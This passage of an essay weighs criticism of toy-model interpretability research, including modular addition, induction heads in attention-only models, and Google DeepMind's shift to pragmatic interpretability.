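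Modular addition fits this criticism well. Its solution uses trigonometry that mathematicians already knew, and researchers understood the solution for multiplication only when they applied other known mathematics. Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures applied only to small networks on one task.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, made a similar shift, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now prefers to start from a question about a real model, choose a task where it can measure success, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Nanda had defended toy language models three years earlier, so his change of emphasis carries some weight. But it doesn't contradict his earlier view, because he had always treated the value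 of toy models as something researchers needed to test.

One reply is that methods need to be tested where the answer can be checked. When a lens shows nothing suspicious in a large model, nobody can be sure whether there was nothing to find or the lens missed it. Researchers can discover such failures in toy models, although success there doesn't show that a method will work at scale. Gao and colleagues also partly meet Casper's standard, since they used a circuit in a readable model to find an error that ordinary models share.

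Casper's objection about solutions people already know how to program applies less to the attention-only language models than to modular addition, because nobody designed the language models' task around a known algorithm, and induction heads were a discovery. His demand for practical usefulness is harder for the 2021 work to meet. That work revealed model errors such as "keep in bay" but didn't show how much they mattered.
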